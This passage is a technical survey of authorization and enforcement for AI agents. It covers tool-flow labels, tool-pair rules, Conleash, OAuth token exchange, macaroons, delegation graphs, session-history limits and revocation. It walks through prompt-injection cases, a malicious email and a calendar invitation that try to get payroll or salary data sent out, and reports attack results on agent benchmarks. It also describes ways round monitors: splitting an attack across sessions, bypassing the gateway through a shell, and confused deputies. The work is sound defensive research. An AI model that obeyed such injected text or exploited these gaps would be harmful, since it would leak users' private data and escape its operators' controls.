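Zhao and colleagues compared the model's labels with the reviewers' decisions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that were correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the model found.

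| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Reads private data | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Sends data out | 81.1% | 99.6% |

A flow through three tools needs all three labels to be right. If the errors are independent, about 60% of the flows built from these labels would be real (0.865 × 0.854 × 0.811), and about 5% of real flows would be missing at least one label. The true error rates may be higher, because the reviewers saw the model's summary and reasoning before they decided.

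A missing label is usually worse than a false one, as with missing links in a permission graph. If a scanner doesn't label the reporting agent as a public sink, no warning about the payroll leak appears.

Labels based on descriptions also depend on what a server's author chose to write. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) instead follows data through a server's code. It looks for places where a caller's input reaches commands, files, databases or the network, and where outside content or sensitive internal data ends up in the results. This could provide evidence for all three labels without relying on the description, but the operator would need the code, which a company that runs a remote server may not share.

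Warnings can also be correct but too common to be useful. Many useful agents read private data, take in outside text and send messages, so a reviewer may see the same warning for nearly all of them and stop paying attention. A single general-purpose tool, such as a shell, can be enough to trigger the warning.

More specific labels make a warning easier to judge. They could record who can send the text, which data the agent can read and who can see the output. The warning "Anyone who emails the invoice mailbox may be able to get payroll published on the web" gives Mara's manager a reason to act, which "This agent has all three ingredients" probably doesn't.

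### Rules for pairs of tools

An operator can forbid a combination instead of warning about it. Acharya and Gupta propose a table with an entry for every ordered pair of tools, including each tool paired with itself, so 20 tools need 400 entries. Each entry is set to allow, deny or audit the agent's use of the second tool after the first in the same sequence of actions. An enforcement point, a component outside the model that checks each tool call and can refuse it, could apply the table quickly.

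The invoice example tests whether such a table can express a danger that arises only when three tools are combined. Let M be the mailbox tool, F the file tool and R the call to the reporting agent. Suppose the company lets the assistant use any two of them in one task, but not all three. The assistant may then read an email and find the matching invoice file (M, F), publish figures from the files (F, R), or publish how many bills arrived by email (M, R).

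A sequence passes if the table allows every pair in it. Since the company allows all three pairs, the sequence M, F, R passes too. To stop it, the company has to deny one of the pairs:

| Denied pair | Is M, F, R blocked? | Is F, M, R blocked? | Acceptable work the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| M then F | Yes | No | Finding the file that an email mentions |
| F then R | Yes | Yes | Publishing figures from files |
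| M then R | Yes | Yes | Publishing the number of bills |

The order F, M, R is also dangerous because the assistant may already have payroll data in its context when it reads the malicious email. So the table either permits the leak or blocks work the company wants. Setting a pair to "audit" avoids this choice but creates a record every time the assistant does that work.

To apply the rule exactly, the enforcement point must record whether the agent has read outside text and private data, and block publishing only if it has read both. Acharya and Gupta's framework includes data labels and a monitor that could do this, but nobody has implemented or tested the framework. They say that proving secure tools stay secure when combined is an open problem.

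*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes merging the policies of all the tools in a session into one set of controls. The aim is to catch sequences of authorised calls that together go beyond what any single tool's policy was meant to allow.

### Permissions that depend on a call's arguments

A label on the file tool can't distinguish the invoice folder from payroll, because the assistant opens both with the same tool. The difference lies in the arguments, the values that the agent supplies with a call, such as a file's location. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe a program called Conleash that takes arguments into account. It sits between an agent application and its MCP servers and summarises each call by four properties:

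| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Source of the data | An exact file, its parent folder, the local machine, the model's context, an internal network or the public internet |
| Destination of the data | The same list |
| Sensitivity | Tainted or untainted |
| Effects | Read, write, delete, run a command or start a process |

"Tainted" here means sensitive, although security researchers often use it for untrusted input. For example, when an agent reads the computer's password file, the source is the local machine, the destination is the model's context, the data is tainted and the effect is "read".

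If the user has already approved something at least as broad in all four respects, Conleash allows a call without asking. Approval for a folder covers the files in it, and approval to read and write covers reading. Otherwise, Conleash asks the user, who can approve the call once or set a wider limit for future calls. Users can also set rules that no approval overrides, such as never sending sensitive files to the public internet. Administrators may not expect that approval for the public internet also covers internal network addresses.

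Conleash tracks sensitive data from one tool call to the next. If the agent compresses a sensitive file, Conleash marks the compressed copy as sensitive too. It always marks the output of an arbitrary command as sensitive, because it can't predict what the command will do. It expresses these rules in Datalog, a language for logical rules, and applies them until nothing new follows. It can therefore stop a leak that involves several tools, whether the attempt resulted from a malicious email or an honest mistake.

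Like a Cedar policy, Conleash could limit the assistant's file tool to the invoice folder. A request for payroll would then require approval. But if the reporting agent runs on the company's network, Conleash would probably classify the call to it as internal and miss the later publication on the web.

Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 50 work sessions recorded by six developers at two companies. In 291 of the 1,435 tool calls, the agent went beyond what the user had approved. Conleash detected 278 of these, or 95.5%. Letting users approve a tool permanently, as many agent applications do, detected none. Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges the risk of each call, detected six, but it is designed to stop inherently dangerous actions. The researchers used Conleash's own definition of exceeding approval, which favours it in this comparison.

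Conleash was less accurate when agents used several servers, where dangerous combinations are most likely. In a larger set of 984 partly artificial sessions, it made every decision correctly in 96.1% of sessions with one server but only 82.6% of those with several. Many of the errors occurred because the language model that fills in the four properties sometimes classified similar calls differently. Filling in the properties also takes 4.69 seconds per call, compared with about 8 milliseconds for applying the rules.

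Other errors came from the limited vocabulary of the rules. For example, Conleash couldn't enforce a rule against inviting external people to calendar events because it couldn't tell company email addresses from outside ones.

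## Following authority through chains of delegation

A request can pass through several programs before any system carries it out. For example, an employee asks an invoice assistant to publish a summary of unpaid bills. The assistant passes the request to a reporting agent, which calls the web publishing system. The publishing system allows actions based on the identity and permissions sent with that last call, and both may have changed as the request was passed along.

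### Impersonation and delegation

Suppose the employee is Lena, who can read the invoice folder, create tickets and publish web pages, but can't open payroll. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways for a program to use her access at another service. In impersonation, the program presents a token that identifies only Lena, so the service can't tell the program from her. In delegation, the token identifies both Lena and the program acting for her.

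Neither impersonation nor delegation is inherently narrower. An impersonation token may cover a single scope or work only once, while a delegation token may cover everything Lena can do. But a delegation token identifies both Lena and the agent, so the publishing system could let Lena delete pages herself but refuse when an agent tries to do so for her. It can't apply that rule with impersonation, because the token identifies only Lena. If a tool uses its builder's stored credentials, the service gets even less information, because those credentials identify neither Lena nor the agent.

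### Exchanging one token for another

The standard by Jones and colleagues, also known as RFC 8693, sets out how a program trades one token for another. In the invoice example, the exchanges could run as follows:

1. Lena signs in, and the assistant receives a token whose subject is Lena.
2. The assistant sends this token to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens. It adds a second token that proves its own identity, names the reporting agent as the destination and lists the scopes it wants.
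3. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. Lena's token may contain a "may_act" entry, which names a party that is allowed to act for her. The server then issues a token for use at the reporting agent, with Lena as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
4. The reporting agent repeats the exchange with the token it has received and proof of its own identity. It gets a token for the publishing system.

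The second token in step 2 is optional, and leaving it out results in impersonation. Even if the assistant sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties, so an operator has to inspect an issued token to find out which arrangement is in use.

The main contents of the last token might look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "web-publishing",
  "sub": "lena",
  "scope": "pages.publish",
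  "act": {
    "sub": "reporting-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
  }
}
```

Here "aud" is the service that should accept the token, and "sub" is the subject. The outer "act" entry (for "actor") names the program now using the token, and the entry nested inside it names the program that acted before it. With more agents, the nesting would go deeper, with the earliest actor innermost.

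The publishing system may not base its decision on the nested entry, because the standard requires a service to use the token's main entries and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as "informational only". If the company had a rule that nothing the invoice assistant requests may go on the web, the publishing system would not be allowed to enforce it by searching the chain for the assistant's name. The company would have to enforce the rule earlier, at the authorization server or in the reporting agent.

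The standard also doesn't require a new token to have narrower permissions than the one before. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scopes and lifetimes to reduce abuse, but the program requests the scopes and the server decides which to grant. In the example, Lena's first token might allow only reading invoices, while the last one allows publishing. The exchange doesn't link the tokens' lifetimes, so cancelling the first doesn't necessarily cancel the last.

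Several proposals try to make the chain more dependable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a delegation path. Their draft defines six profiles that supply such rules and differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that existing specifications don't represent actors consistently across token types or classify what kind of entity an actor is, so a service may be unable to tell whether a name in the chain belongs to a person or an agent. Both documents are drafts, and *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace a request back to the person who started it.

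### Attenuation as an intersection

Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may shrink at each step but never grow. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, express it as an intersection. If a request passes through agents or services 0 to *k*, and Tᵢ is the set of tools that number *i* may use, the tools available at the end of the path are:

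T(path) = T₀ ∩ T₁ ∩ … ∩ Tₖ

Since an intersection can't contain anything that is missing from one of its sets, no step can add a tool. Tripathi and colleagues check the user's role separately, which has the same effect as putting the user's own set at the front. For Lena's request, with operations in place of tools, the calculation might be:

| Step | What this party may do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
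| Lena | Read invoices, create tickets, publish pages | Read invoices, create tickets, publish pages |
| Invoice assistant | Read invoices, read payroll, create tickets, publish pages | Read invoices, create tickets, publish pages |
| Reporting agent | Read invoices, read payroll, publish pages | Read invoices, publish pages |

Payroll never enters the result, although both agents can read it, because Lena can't. Creating tickets drops out at the last step.

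The table differs from the original example in one respect. In the original, the invoice assistant had no permission to publish pages and could only call an agent that did. Under the strict rule, the permission to publish would be lost at the assistant's step, and the reporting agent couldn't do its job. To keep the chain working, the company has to count publishing among the permissions the assistant may pass on, even if the assistant has no publishing tool. This is a drawback of the intersection rule, because companies often create specialist agents so that the agent in charge doesn't need every permission itself.

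The same paper applies similar rules to other limits. If any agent on the path needs human approval for an action, the whole path needs it. A called agent's budget can't exceed what its caller has left. That limit alone isn't enough when several agents run at once, since a caller with $10 left could call three agents with $10 each. Tripathi and colleagues also require that the amounts reserved for the called agents, plus whatever the caller keeps, total no more than $10.

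### When the second agent uses its own credentials

The intersection describes what should happen, but the target systems enforce it only if the request reaches them with the reduced permissions. Suppose the reporting agent ignores the token it received for Lena and signs in with its own account. The systems then check that account alone:

| How the reporting agent signs in | What Lena's request can lead to |
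|---|---|
| With the reduced permissions | Read invoices, publish pages |
| With its own account | Read invoices, read payroll, publish pages |

The assistant can reach payroll again through the reporting agent, which has become a confused deputy (a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a requester who lacks it). Narrowing the assistant's own permissions would not help, because this access does not depend on them.

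To prevent this, an enforcement point has to compare each call with the whole path before the reporting agent's credentials come into play. Tripathi and colleagues prove that their rules never widen authority, but the proof assumes that the enforcement point has correct facts about the user, the tools and the data. They express the limit as:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(wrong facts) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

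The proof covers only the last term. A mislabelled document or an outdated tool description falls under the first. In their evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of events that violated policy and completed 86.9% of tasks. They interpret the remaining failures mainly as problems with the facts, so an operator who adopts such a system would still need an accurate inventory.

### Macaroons and Biscuit tokens

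In token exchange, a program has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token. Some token formats let the holder narrow a token without asking anyone. Google researchers introduced one of these, called macaroons, in 2014. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The service that issues it has a secret key *K* and calculates the signature with a keyed hash, a function H that is easy to compute forwards but impractical to reverse:

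s₀ = H(K, identifier)

s₁ = H(s₀, first caveat)

s₂ = H(s₁, second caveat)

The token contains only the latest signature. Suppose the assistant holds a macaroon for publishing web pages, with signature s₀. It adds the caveat "only the page /unpaid-bills", calculates s₁, and passes on the new token without s₀. The reporting agent can add "only before 17:00" by calculating s₂. It can't remove the assistant's caveat, because that would require s₀, which it can't work out from s₁. When the publishing system receives the token, it repeats the calculation from *K* and compares the result with the token's signature. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

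A caveat can only reduce what the token permits, even if it is carelessly written. But it restricts only that token. The assistant still has its original, broader macaroon, and the caveat doesn't stop the reporting agent from using a different credential.

Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify a Biscuit token, whereas checking a macaroon requires the secret key. A Biscuit token starts with a block in which the issuer uses a form of Datalog to state the rights it grants. Holders append further blocks containing checks that a request must pass. A holder can also seal the token to prevent anyone from adding more blocks.

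For an auditor, these formats differ in what they reveal:

| What the auditor wants to know | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which rights the issuer granted | Often only an identifier, which the auditor has to look up | Usually stated in the first block |
| Which restrictions apply | Listed, though some may be encrypted for an outside service | Listed |
| Whether anyone has tampered with the token | Only with the secret key | Yes, with the public key |
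| Who added each restriction | Not recorded by default | Only if an identifiable party signed the block |

Both formats therefore record how authority shrank more reliably than they record who passed it on. By contrast, an OAuth token with nested actors names the parties but not the permissions each one held. An auditor needs both kinds of information to confirm that authority shrank and to trace the request to a person.

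### Delegation as a set of relationships

A company can also keep delegations in a central graph and look them up whenever an agent makes a request. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, build on relationship-based access control, in which a permission follows from relationships such as "Lena is a viewer of this folder". They add relationships between people and agents, and between agents and the agents they call. An agent may view a folder if it meets both of these conditions:

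- A chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person who may view the folder.
- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the folder. (A scope here is an area of work, such as a project or department, rather than a label on a token.)

Each delegation can have conditions, such as an expiry time, a network location or approval by several people. It can also have a depth limit, where zero means that the agent can't delegate further. Because the graph holds the current state, a change to it affects the next request without anyone issuing new tokens.

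This model avoids the difficulty with specialist agents because the permission comes from the person at the start of the chain, so the agents in the middle don't need it themselves. Their access then has to be limited mainly by the scope. If Lena delegates to the assistant without conditions, and the assistant's session covers the whole finance department, the assistant can view everything in finance that Lena can.

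Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their model allows an agent's request, some person has the permission, a valid chain connects that person to the agent, and the agent's session is in scope. The proof doesn't establish that this person made the request. Suppose Mara, who can read payroll, and Lena, who can't, both delegate to the same invoice assistant. Mara's delegation gives the assistant a valid chain to someone who can read the payroll folder. If Mara has also started a session whose scope covers payroll, a check that considers only the assistant and the folder would pass even while the assistant is working for Lena. For a shared agent, the check also needs to identify the person behind the current request. Giving each user a separate agent identity would work too.

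The extra lookups add an acceptable delay. Ibrahim and Li tested the model on artificial data that imitated Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relationships. Even in the largest case, the median check took about 7 milliseconds. The average time rose more than the median, to 2.2 times that of the same system without agents, because a few checks were much slower.

### Answers that several people will read

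Everything so far concerns one user, but people also put agents in shared workspaces such as chat channels. If Mara asks the assistant about salaries in a channel that Lena can read, a check on Mara's permissions passes, and the answer shows Lena something she couldn't have opened. To prevent this, the assistant has to use only documents that every reader may see:

usable documents = Read(p₁) ∩ Read(p₂) ∩ … ∩ Read(pₙ)

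Here Read(p) is the set of documents that person *p* may read, and the channel has *n* readers. If Mara can read invoices and payroll and Lena can read only invoices, the assistant may use invoices. If Tom joins and can read neither, the assistant can't answer because no documents are left for it to use.

This rule is too strict for an assistant meant to help people like Tom. The company could give all forty employees permission to read a short status record for each invoice, and the assistant could then answer from those records without breaking the rule. Exempting the assistant from the rule would be easier, but it would also allow the assistant to disclose payroll data.

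Checking each document against each reader takes *n* × *d* checks for *n* readers and *d* documents. For 40 readers and 25 documents, that is 1,000 checks, which would take about 7 seconds in sequence at the median speed Ibrahim and Li measured. For 5,000 readers and 200 documents, it is a million checks and nearly two hours. A system can save time by running many checks at once and dropping a document as soon as one reader lacks access. Checking groups instead of individual readers saves more. If the channel's members are exactly the finance group and that group may read a folder, one check replaces thousands. This saving disappears when a channel includes guests or when individual documents have their own exceptions.

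Storing the results would also save time, but they go out of date when somebody's permissions change or a new person joins. A new member can often read old messages, so an answer that was acceptable on Monday may reach the wrong person on Friday. The system would have to check again when someone opens the message, or limit answers to what every possible member may see. On a public web page, that limit would leave only public information.

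The check must also cover everything the model has read, not just the documents it cites. If payroll data is in the model's context, it can affect an answer that mentions only invoices. A cautious system would start a new session for each audience, so material from a private conversation can't enter a shared one.

### MCP servers that can't tell callers apart

Delegation chains often end at an MCP server, which holds credentials for another service and uses them to carry out tool calls. If the server doesn't check who is calling, anyone who can reach it can use those credentials. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. For example, they found a server for the chat service Slack that signs in once with a privileged token and then uses it for every call, so Slack receives only valid requests from the usual account.

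The researchers built MCPAuthChecker, a program that they applied to 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It finds the places in a server's code where a tool call starts a concrete operation. It then follows each path from there to sensitive actions, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for a check that applies to the current call. When the code contains authorization logic but its effect is unclear, the program runs the server and tests whether a call succeeds without a new check.

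Adding up the paper's breakdown gives these totals:

| Result | Servers |
|---|---|
| Secure: authorizes each call correctly | 2,554 |
| Insecure | 2,846 |
| Insecure because it has no authorization check | 1,279 |
| Insecure because it checks once and stores the result | 242 |
| Insecure because its checks at runtime are partial or rely on what is in memory | 1,639 |
| In neither group | 737 |

The three kinds of insecure server add up to more than 2,846, presumably because some servers have several faults. Huang and colleagues report that 46.4% of all 6,137 servers are insecure. Among the 5,400 that the breakdown classifies, the share is about 53%. Popular projects were no safer, as 43 of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code, were insecure.

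In a sample of 100 projects, the program's recall for detecting authorization was 92.3% for Python and 90.1% for the other two languages, with false positive rates below 5%. If it misses a real check, a secure server may count as insecure.

The 46.4% doesn't measure how many servers can be attacked in practice, because an attacker also has to be able to reach the server. A server that runs on one developer's laptop and accepts only local calls is less exposed than one on the internet, though other programs on the laptop might still use it. In a separate look at 87 popular MCP-related projects, the researchers found eight (about 9%) with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The 9% is probably a better guide to the most serious danger, but the 46.4% is more useful to an operator tracing authority. It suggests that a permission graph should link everyone who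 can reach an MCP server to the server's stored account, unless somebody has confirmed that the server distinguishes its callers.

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the servers' developers rather than to MCP itself. MCP allows a server to reuse an authorization but doesn't specify which callers that authorization should cover.

### No shared vocabulary for scopes

An intersection works only if the same access has the same name in every set. The example used "read payroll" for both agents, but the assistant reads a folder in the file store, while the reporting agent reads `reports/payroll/summary.csv` in AWS storage. A program that compares these names can't tell that both locations contain salaries. *AI Identity* describes a general problem in which services have no common vocabulary for comparing scopes from one step to the next, so they can't automatically reject a step that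 widens access. Comparing scopes is even harder between companies, where the receiving service may have no shared definition of what the sender's scopes cover.

The formal models don't specify how to translate permissions from one product to another. Tripathi and colleagues assume that every agent's permissions come from a single set of tools. Ibrahim and Li let each system's designer decide which scopes are narrower than others. In their coding-agent example, they combine GitHub and Google Drive by treating repositories and folders as the same kind of container, and GitHub teams as groups. Someone has to create and maintain such a translation for every pair of products in a chain.

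A mistake in the translation can remove access or add it. If the translation gives one kind of access two names, the intersection drops that access and the agent fails at a task, which somebody will probably notice. If it gives two kinds of access the same name, the intersection keeps both, and the agent can gain authority without triggering an error. For example, a translation might treat "edit" in a document store and "write" in a code repository as equivalent. At a company where new code goes live automatically, an agent with permission to correct a document could then change the company's website.

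## Tracking authority while the agent runs

The calculation that narrows Lena's request at each step is correct only at the moment it runs. Before the next tool call, a temporary grant may expire, a server may add a tool, or Mara may withdraw her delegation. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent that called it changes its plan, and that a stored result can outlast access to its source. Someone may also withdraw approval for a message while it is waiting to be sent.

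Expiry times solve only part of this problem. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after the task has finished or expire halfway through. An agent may also expand what it can do. For example, a coding agent that installs a software package can then do whatever the package can do.

### Authority as a changing state

An operator can treat an agent's authority as the product of a state that events update. Let S(t) be the state at time *t*. It contains the grants in force, the available tools, the delegated tasks still running, the current approvals, the data the agent holds, and how much it has used of any limit. Then:

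S after an event = update(S before the event, event)

authority at time *t* = everything reachable from S(t)

"Reachable" covers both the routes in a permission graph and the effects of combining permissions, calculated from the current state. A live view needs to receive at least these events:

| Event | Where the news comes from | Effect on authority |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds, changes or removes a permission | The system that holds the permission | Widens or narrows it |
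| A grant or token expires | A clock, since often nobody sends a message | Narrows it |
| A tool appears, changes or disappears | The tool's server or a gateway | Widens or narrows it |
| The agent reads data | The enforcement point | Adds something the agent could disclose |
| The agent delegates a task, or the task ends | The agent framework | Adds or removes a route |
| Someone gives or withdraws an approval | The approval system | Widens or narrows it |
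| The agent uses part of a limit | The enforcement point | Narrows it |
| A call gets no reply | The enforcement point | Unknown, because the action may have happened |

Permission lists don't include data the agent has already read, so that data is easy to overlook. For example, the invoice assistant might read the payroll folder at 10:15, and an administrator might remove Mara's access to that folder at 10:30. A permission graph built at 10:45 would show no route to payroll, but the assistant could still publish the salaries it had read. To prevent this, the company would also have to close the session and delete any copies the assistant had made.

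If the event recording a new grant never arrives, a reviewer underestimates the agent's permissions, while an enforcement point only refuses a legitimate call. A missing revocation event leads the reviewer to overestimate those permissions and the enforcement point to allow a call it should have refused.

### One tool call, step by step

Lena asks the invoice assistant to publish a page of unpaid bills. The assistant has already read a supplier's email and some invoice files. All its tool calls pass through a gateway, which has a rule that the assistant may not publish anything once it has read both outside text and payroll. The call goes through these steps:

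1. The assistant requests a call to the reporting agent, with the text of the page as an argument. The gateway makes a fixed copy of the whole request.
2. The gateway identifies the assistant and Lena, then looks up their current grants. It confirms that Lena may publish pages and that her delegation to the assistant is still valid.
3. The gateway checks the session's history. The assistant has read outside text but not payroll, so the rule allows publication.
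4. The gateway decides to allow the call and records the decision.
5. The gateway adds the publication to the session's history, deducts it from any limit, and sends the fixed copy to the reporting agent.

The fixed copy prevents the request from changing between the check and the action. *The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, Cloudflare, August 2026) explains that a secure token isn't enough for this, because one standard way of tying a token to its holder covers the request's web address and method but not its body or the tool's arguments.

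The second step can include more than permissions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes checking three things: the delegation, rules signed by the agent's owner, and the target site's description of the action's effects, such as whether they can be undone. The strictest of the three results applies. If the owner's rules call for human review, a reviewer's approval satisfies them but can't override a refusal based on the delegation.

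The gateway also has to update the history before it checks the session's next call. Otherwise, the assistant could request "read payroll" and "publish" at the same time. Both calls would pass because the history contained neither, and the assistant could publish payroll data if the read finished first.

### Where to put the enforcement point

An enforcement point can apply a rule only if it has the facts the rule depends on, and it can stop only the calls that reach it. The usual locations differ in both respects:

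| Location | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The user's request, the steps so far and where an argument came from | Calls that a script or another agent makes outside the framework |
| Gateway in front of the tools | The tool, its arguments, the token and earlier calls through the gateway | The reason for the call, and tools the agent reaches by another route |
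| Target service | The actual resource, its current permissions and every request for it | The task, the person behind a shared account and what the agent has read elsewhere |

Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. If the framework tracks where text came from, a guard inside it can block the email because the request came from an invitation. A wrapper around the email tool can block outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A gateway at the email service receives only a valid token and an outside address, so it has to block all such messages or let this one through.

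The framework therefore has the best information, but an agent that finds another route to the email service avoids its check. Only a check at the service can then guarantee a refusal. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers. Silverlock adds controls on outbound network traffic, because checking every tool call achieves little if the agent can open its own connection to the internet. Network controls can usually detect where a connection goes, but often not what it carries.

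Any access that the live view doesn't cover is also missing from its history. If the assistant opens payroll through a shell that bypasses the gateway, the gateway will have no record of the read and will still allow the assistant to publish.

### Limits based on session history

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes an enforcement point that keeps this kind of history. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it may not complete in one session (X). When one agent delegates to another, the system combines their scopes:

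(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The first three parts can only shrink, as in ordinary attenuation. The list of forbidden combinations can only grow, so a called agent can't drop a restriction that applied to its caller.

The system can forbid pairs of actions or longer ordered sequences. Longer sequences can block the use of all three of the assistant's tools together while still allowing every pair, which the table of tool pairs couldn't do. For example, the company could forbid "read email, read file, publish" and "read file, read email, publish". But these rules apply to types of action, so unless the company gives opening payroll its own type, they would also stop the assistant from publishing invoice figures after reading an email.

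Muruaga proves that an agent can't complete a forbidden combination of actions, because completing it requires a last action, which the system refuses when the others are already in the history. The proof assumes that the system considers calls one at a time and that the list of forbidden combinations stays fixed during the session. The list must also include a combination that every unwanted outcome requires, which is the hardest condition to meet.

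The system also sets six limits for each session, including how many times authority may pass to another agent and how many irreversible actions the session may take. One limit caps the total potential damage, or "blast radius". An administrator gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent can use a resource only if its weight fits within what remains of the limit. If the limit is 1 and payroll weighs 0.6, the agent can't use payroll once the session has used 0.5 on other resources. A called agent inherits the amount already used, so delegation doesn't reset the total. The proof covers only a single chain of agents, so parallel agents would presumably need a shared total, as in Tripathi and colleagues' budget rule.

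Muruaga tested the system on existing benchmarks. In AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. The results therefore don't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack.

| Benchmark and attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
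| InjecAgent, stealing data, with one forbidden pair missing from the list | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The zeros show that the rules work against attacks they cover, but they are weaker evidence about attacks nobody anticipated. The second row shows how much protection a single omission can remove. Most of the direct harm got through because it needed only one permitted action, such as a payment, so there was no combination to detect. In a third benchmark, 60 of 400 attacks succeeded because two kinds of export tool had the label "write" instead of one for sending data out.

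Stopping many of these attacks may not require session history. Muruaga also ran Progent, a system that applies rules to the name and arguments of each call. In that comparison, no attack succeeded against either system, and the agents completed about the same number of tasks with each. A rule such as "send money only to known accounts" can stop a theft without a record of earlier calls. Session history is more useful when every call looks acceptable by itself.

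The restrictions also blocked legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve risky actions. The check itself was fast, taking a median of 0.05 milliseconds and less than 0.25 milliseconds in 99% of cases. These times were measured on an idle machine and exclude network time.

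An attacker can also get around the history by splitting an attack across sessions. If the assistant saves payroll data to a file today and publishes the file tomorrow, the second session starts with an empty history. Muruaga acknowledges this limitation. A company could keep one history for each agent or user, but the restrictions would then accumulate until the agent could do very little.

### Rules over event graphs

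A history records the order of events but not whether one contributed to another. An event graph adds links for these connections, for instance from a file to a summary and from the summary to a published page. Zhou and Zhang describe two monitors of this kind. SEAgent looks for patterns in a graph of interactions between agents, and a system by Palumbo and colleagues applies rules written in Datalog to a graph of events. For the invoice assistant, such rules might be:

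```
flows(x, z)  if  flows(x, y) and flows(y, z)
block(page)  if  payroll(file) and flows(file, page)
```

The first rule follows data through any number of steps. The second blocks a page if payroll data contributed to it, even if another agent wrote the page. Unlike a session history, these rules would still allow the assistant to publish invoice totals after an unrelated payroll task.

That advantage depends on keeping the two tasks apart, because a cautious monitor has to link every document in the model's context to every later output. If the assistant handles both tasks in one conversation, a monitor using the graph blocks the invoice page, just as one using a simple history would. The monitor can be more precise if the assistant starts a fresh context for each task, or if ordinary code rather than the model copies the invoice figures to the page.

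The graph also grows as the agent works. Surapani and colleagues warn that after dozens of calls and searches through thousands of documents, querying it before every action can take a lot of computation.

### Revoking one delegation among several

Withdrawing a delegation is more complicated when two agents delegate to the same one. Suppose the invoice assistant and a month-end agent both delegate to the reporting agent, which delegates to a layout agent. The company then withdraws the invoice assistant's delegation to the reporting agent. If the software also cancels every delegation below that one, the reporting agent can no longer use the layout agent, and the month-end report fails too.

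Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose their authority:

agents that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G without *e*)

G is the graph of delegations, *e* is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents with a valid route from a trusted starting point. The sign \ means "except those in". In the example, the result is empty because both shared agents still have a route through the month-end agent.

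The opposite mistake occurs when a chain crosses into another organisation. If the layout agent belongs to a supplier and the reporting agent loses its last route, a program that searches only the company's own records will cancel the reporting agent's authority but leave the layout agent's in place.

Withdrawing several delegations at once causes another problem. If the company withdraws both delegations to the reporting agent, that agent should lose its authority. But a program that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph finds the other route still there each time, so it revokes nothing. Liu and colleagues found that, in random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals. Removing all the withdrawn delegations from the graph before searching for remaining routes avoids the error.

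They also recorded workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, using 25 combinations of workflow and input. More than half contained an agent with several callers. Across 1,960 withdrawals, cancelling everything below the link gave the right result in 35.7% of cases. Searching a single organisation's records did so in 49%, and missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed an organisational boundary. The researchers designed the workflows and ran each combination 20 times, so these figures show that the errors happen but not how often they occur in practice.

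The calculation takes about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signatures that prove the result takes about 460 milliseconds, but a system does this only when it receives a revocation, not for every tool call.

VERA's rule assumes that one valid route is enough to give an agent authority. An action that needs approval from two managers requires a different formula, because losing either approval should end the authority. The rule determines which agents keep their authority but not which of their tasks should continue. For example, the reporting agent may still be working on a page for the invoice assistant when the company withdraws the delegation. The reporting agent keeps its general authority to publish, so the company also has to find and cancel the tasks that arrived through that delegation.

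### When permitted reads add up

An agent can learn something it was never meant to know using only permitted requests. Surapani and colleagues compare this with a long-studied weakness of databases that release only statistics. For example, a database might block queries for Tom's salary but allow queries for group totals. If his team of eight earns $412,000 in total and the other seven members earn $359,000, Tom earns $53,000.

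Agents make the problem harder because they combine different kinds of sources in ordinary language. An assistant that can read calendars, emails and contacts may work out a relationship that isn't recorded in any of them. At a company, a few meetings with one law firm, a new folder name and an unusual invoice might reveal a planned takeover. Database defences such as auditing queries or adding noise to answers don't transfer directly to this mix of sources.

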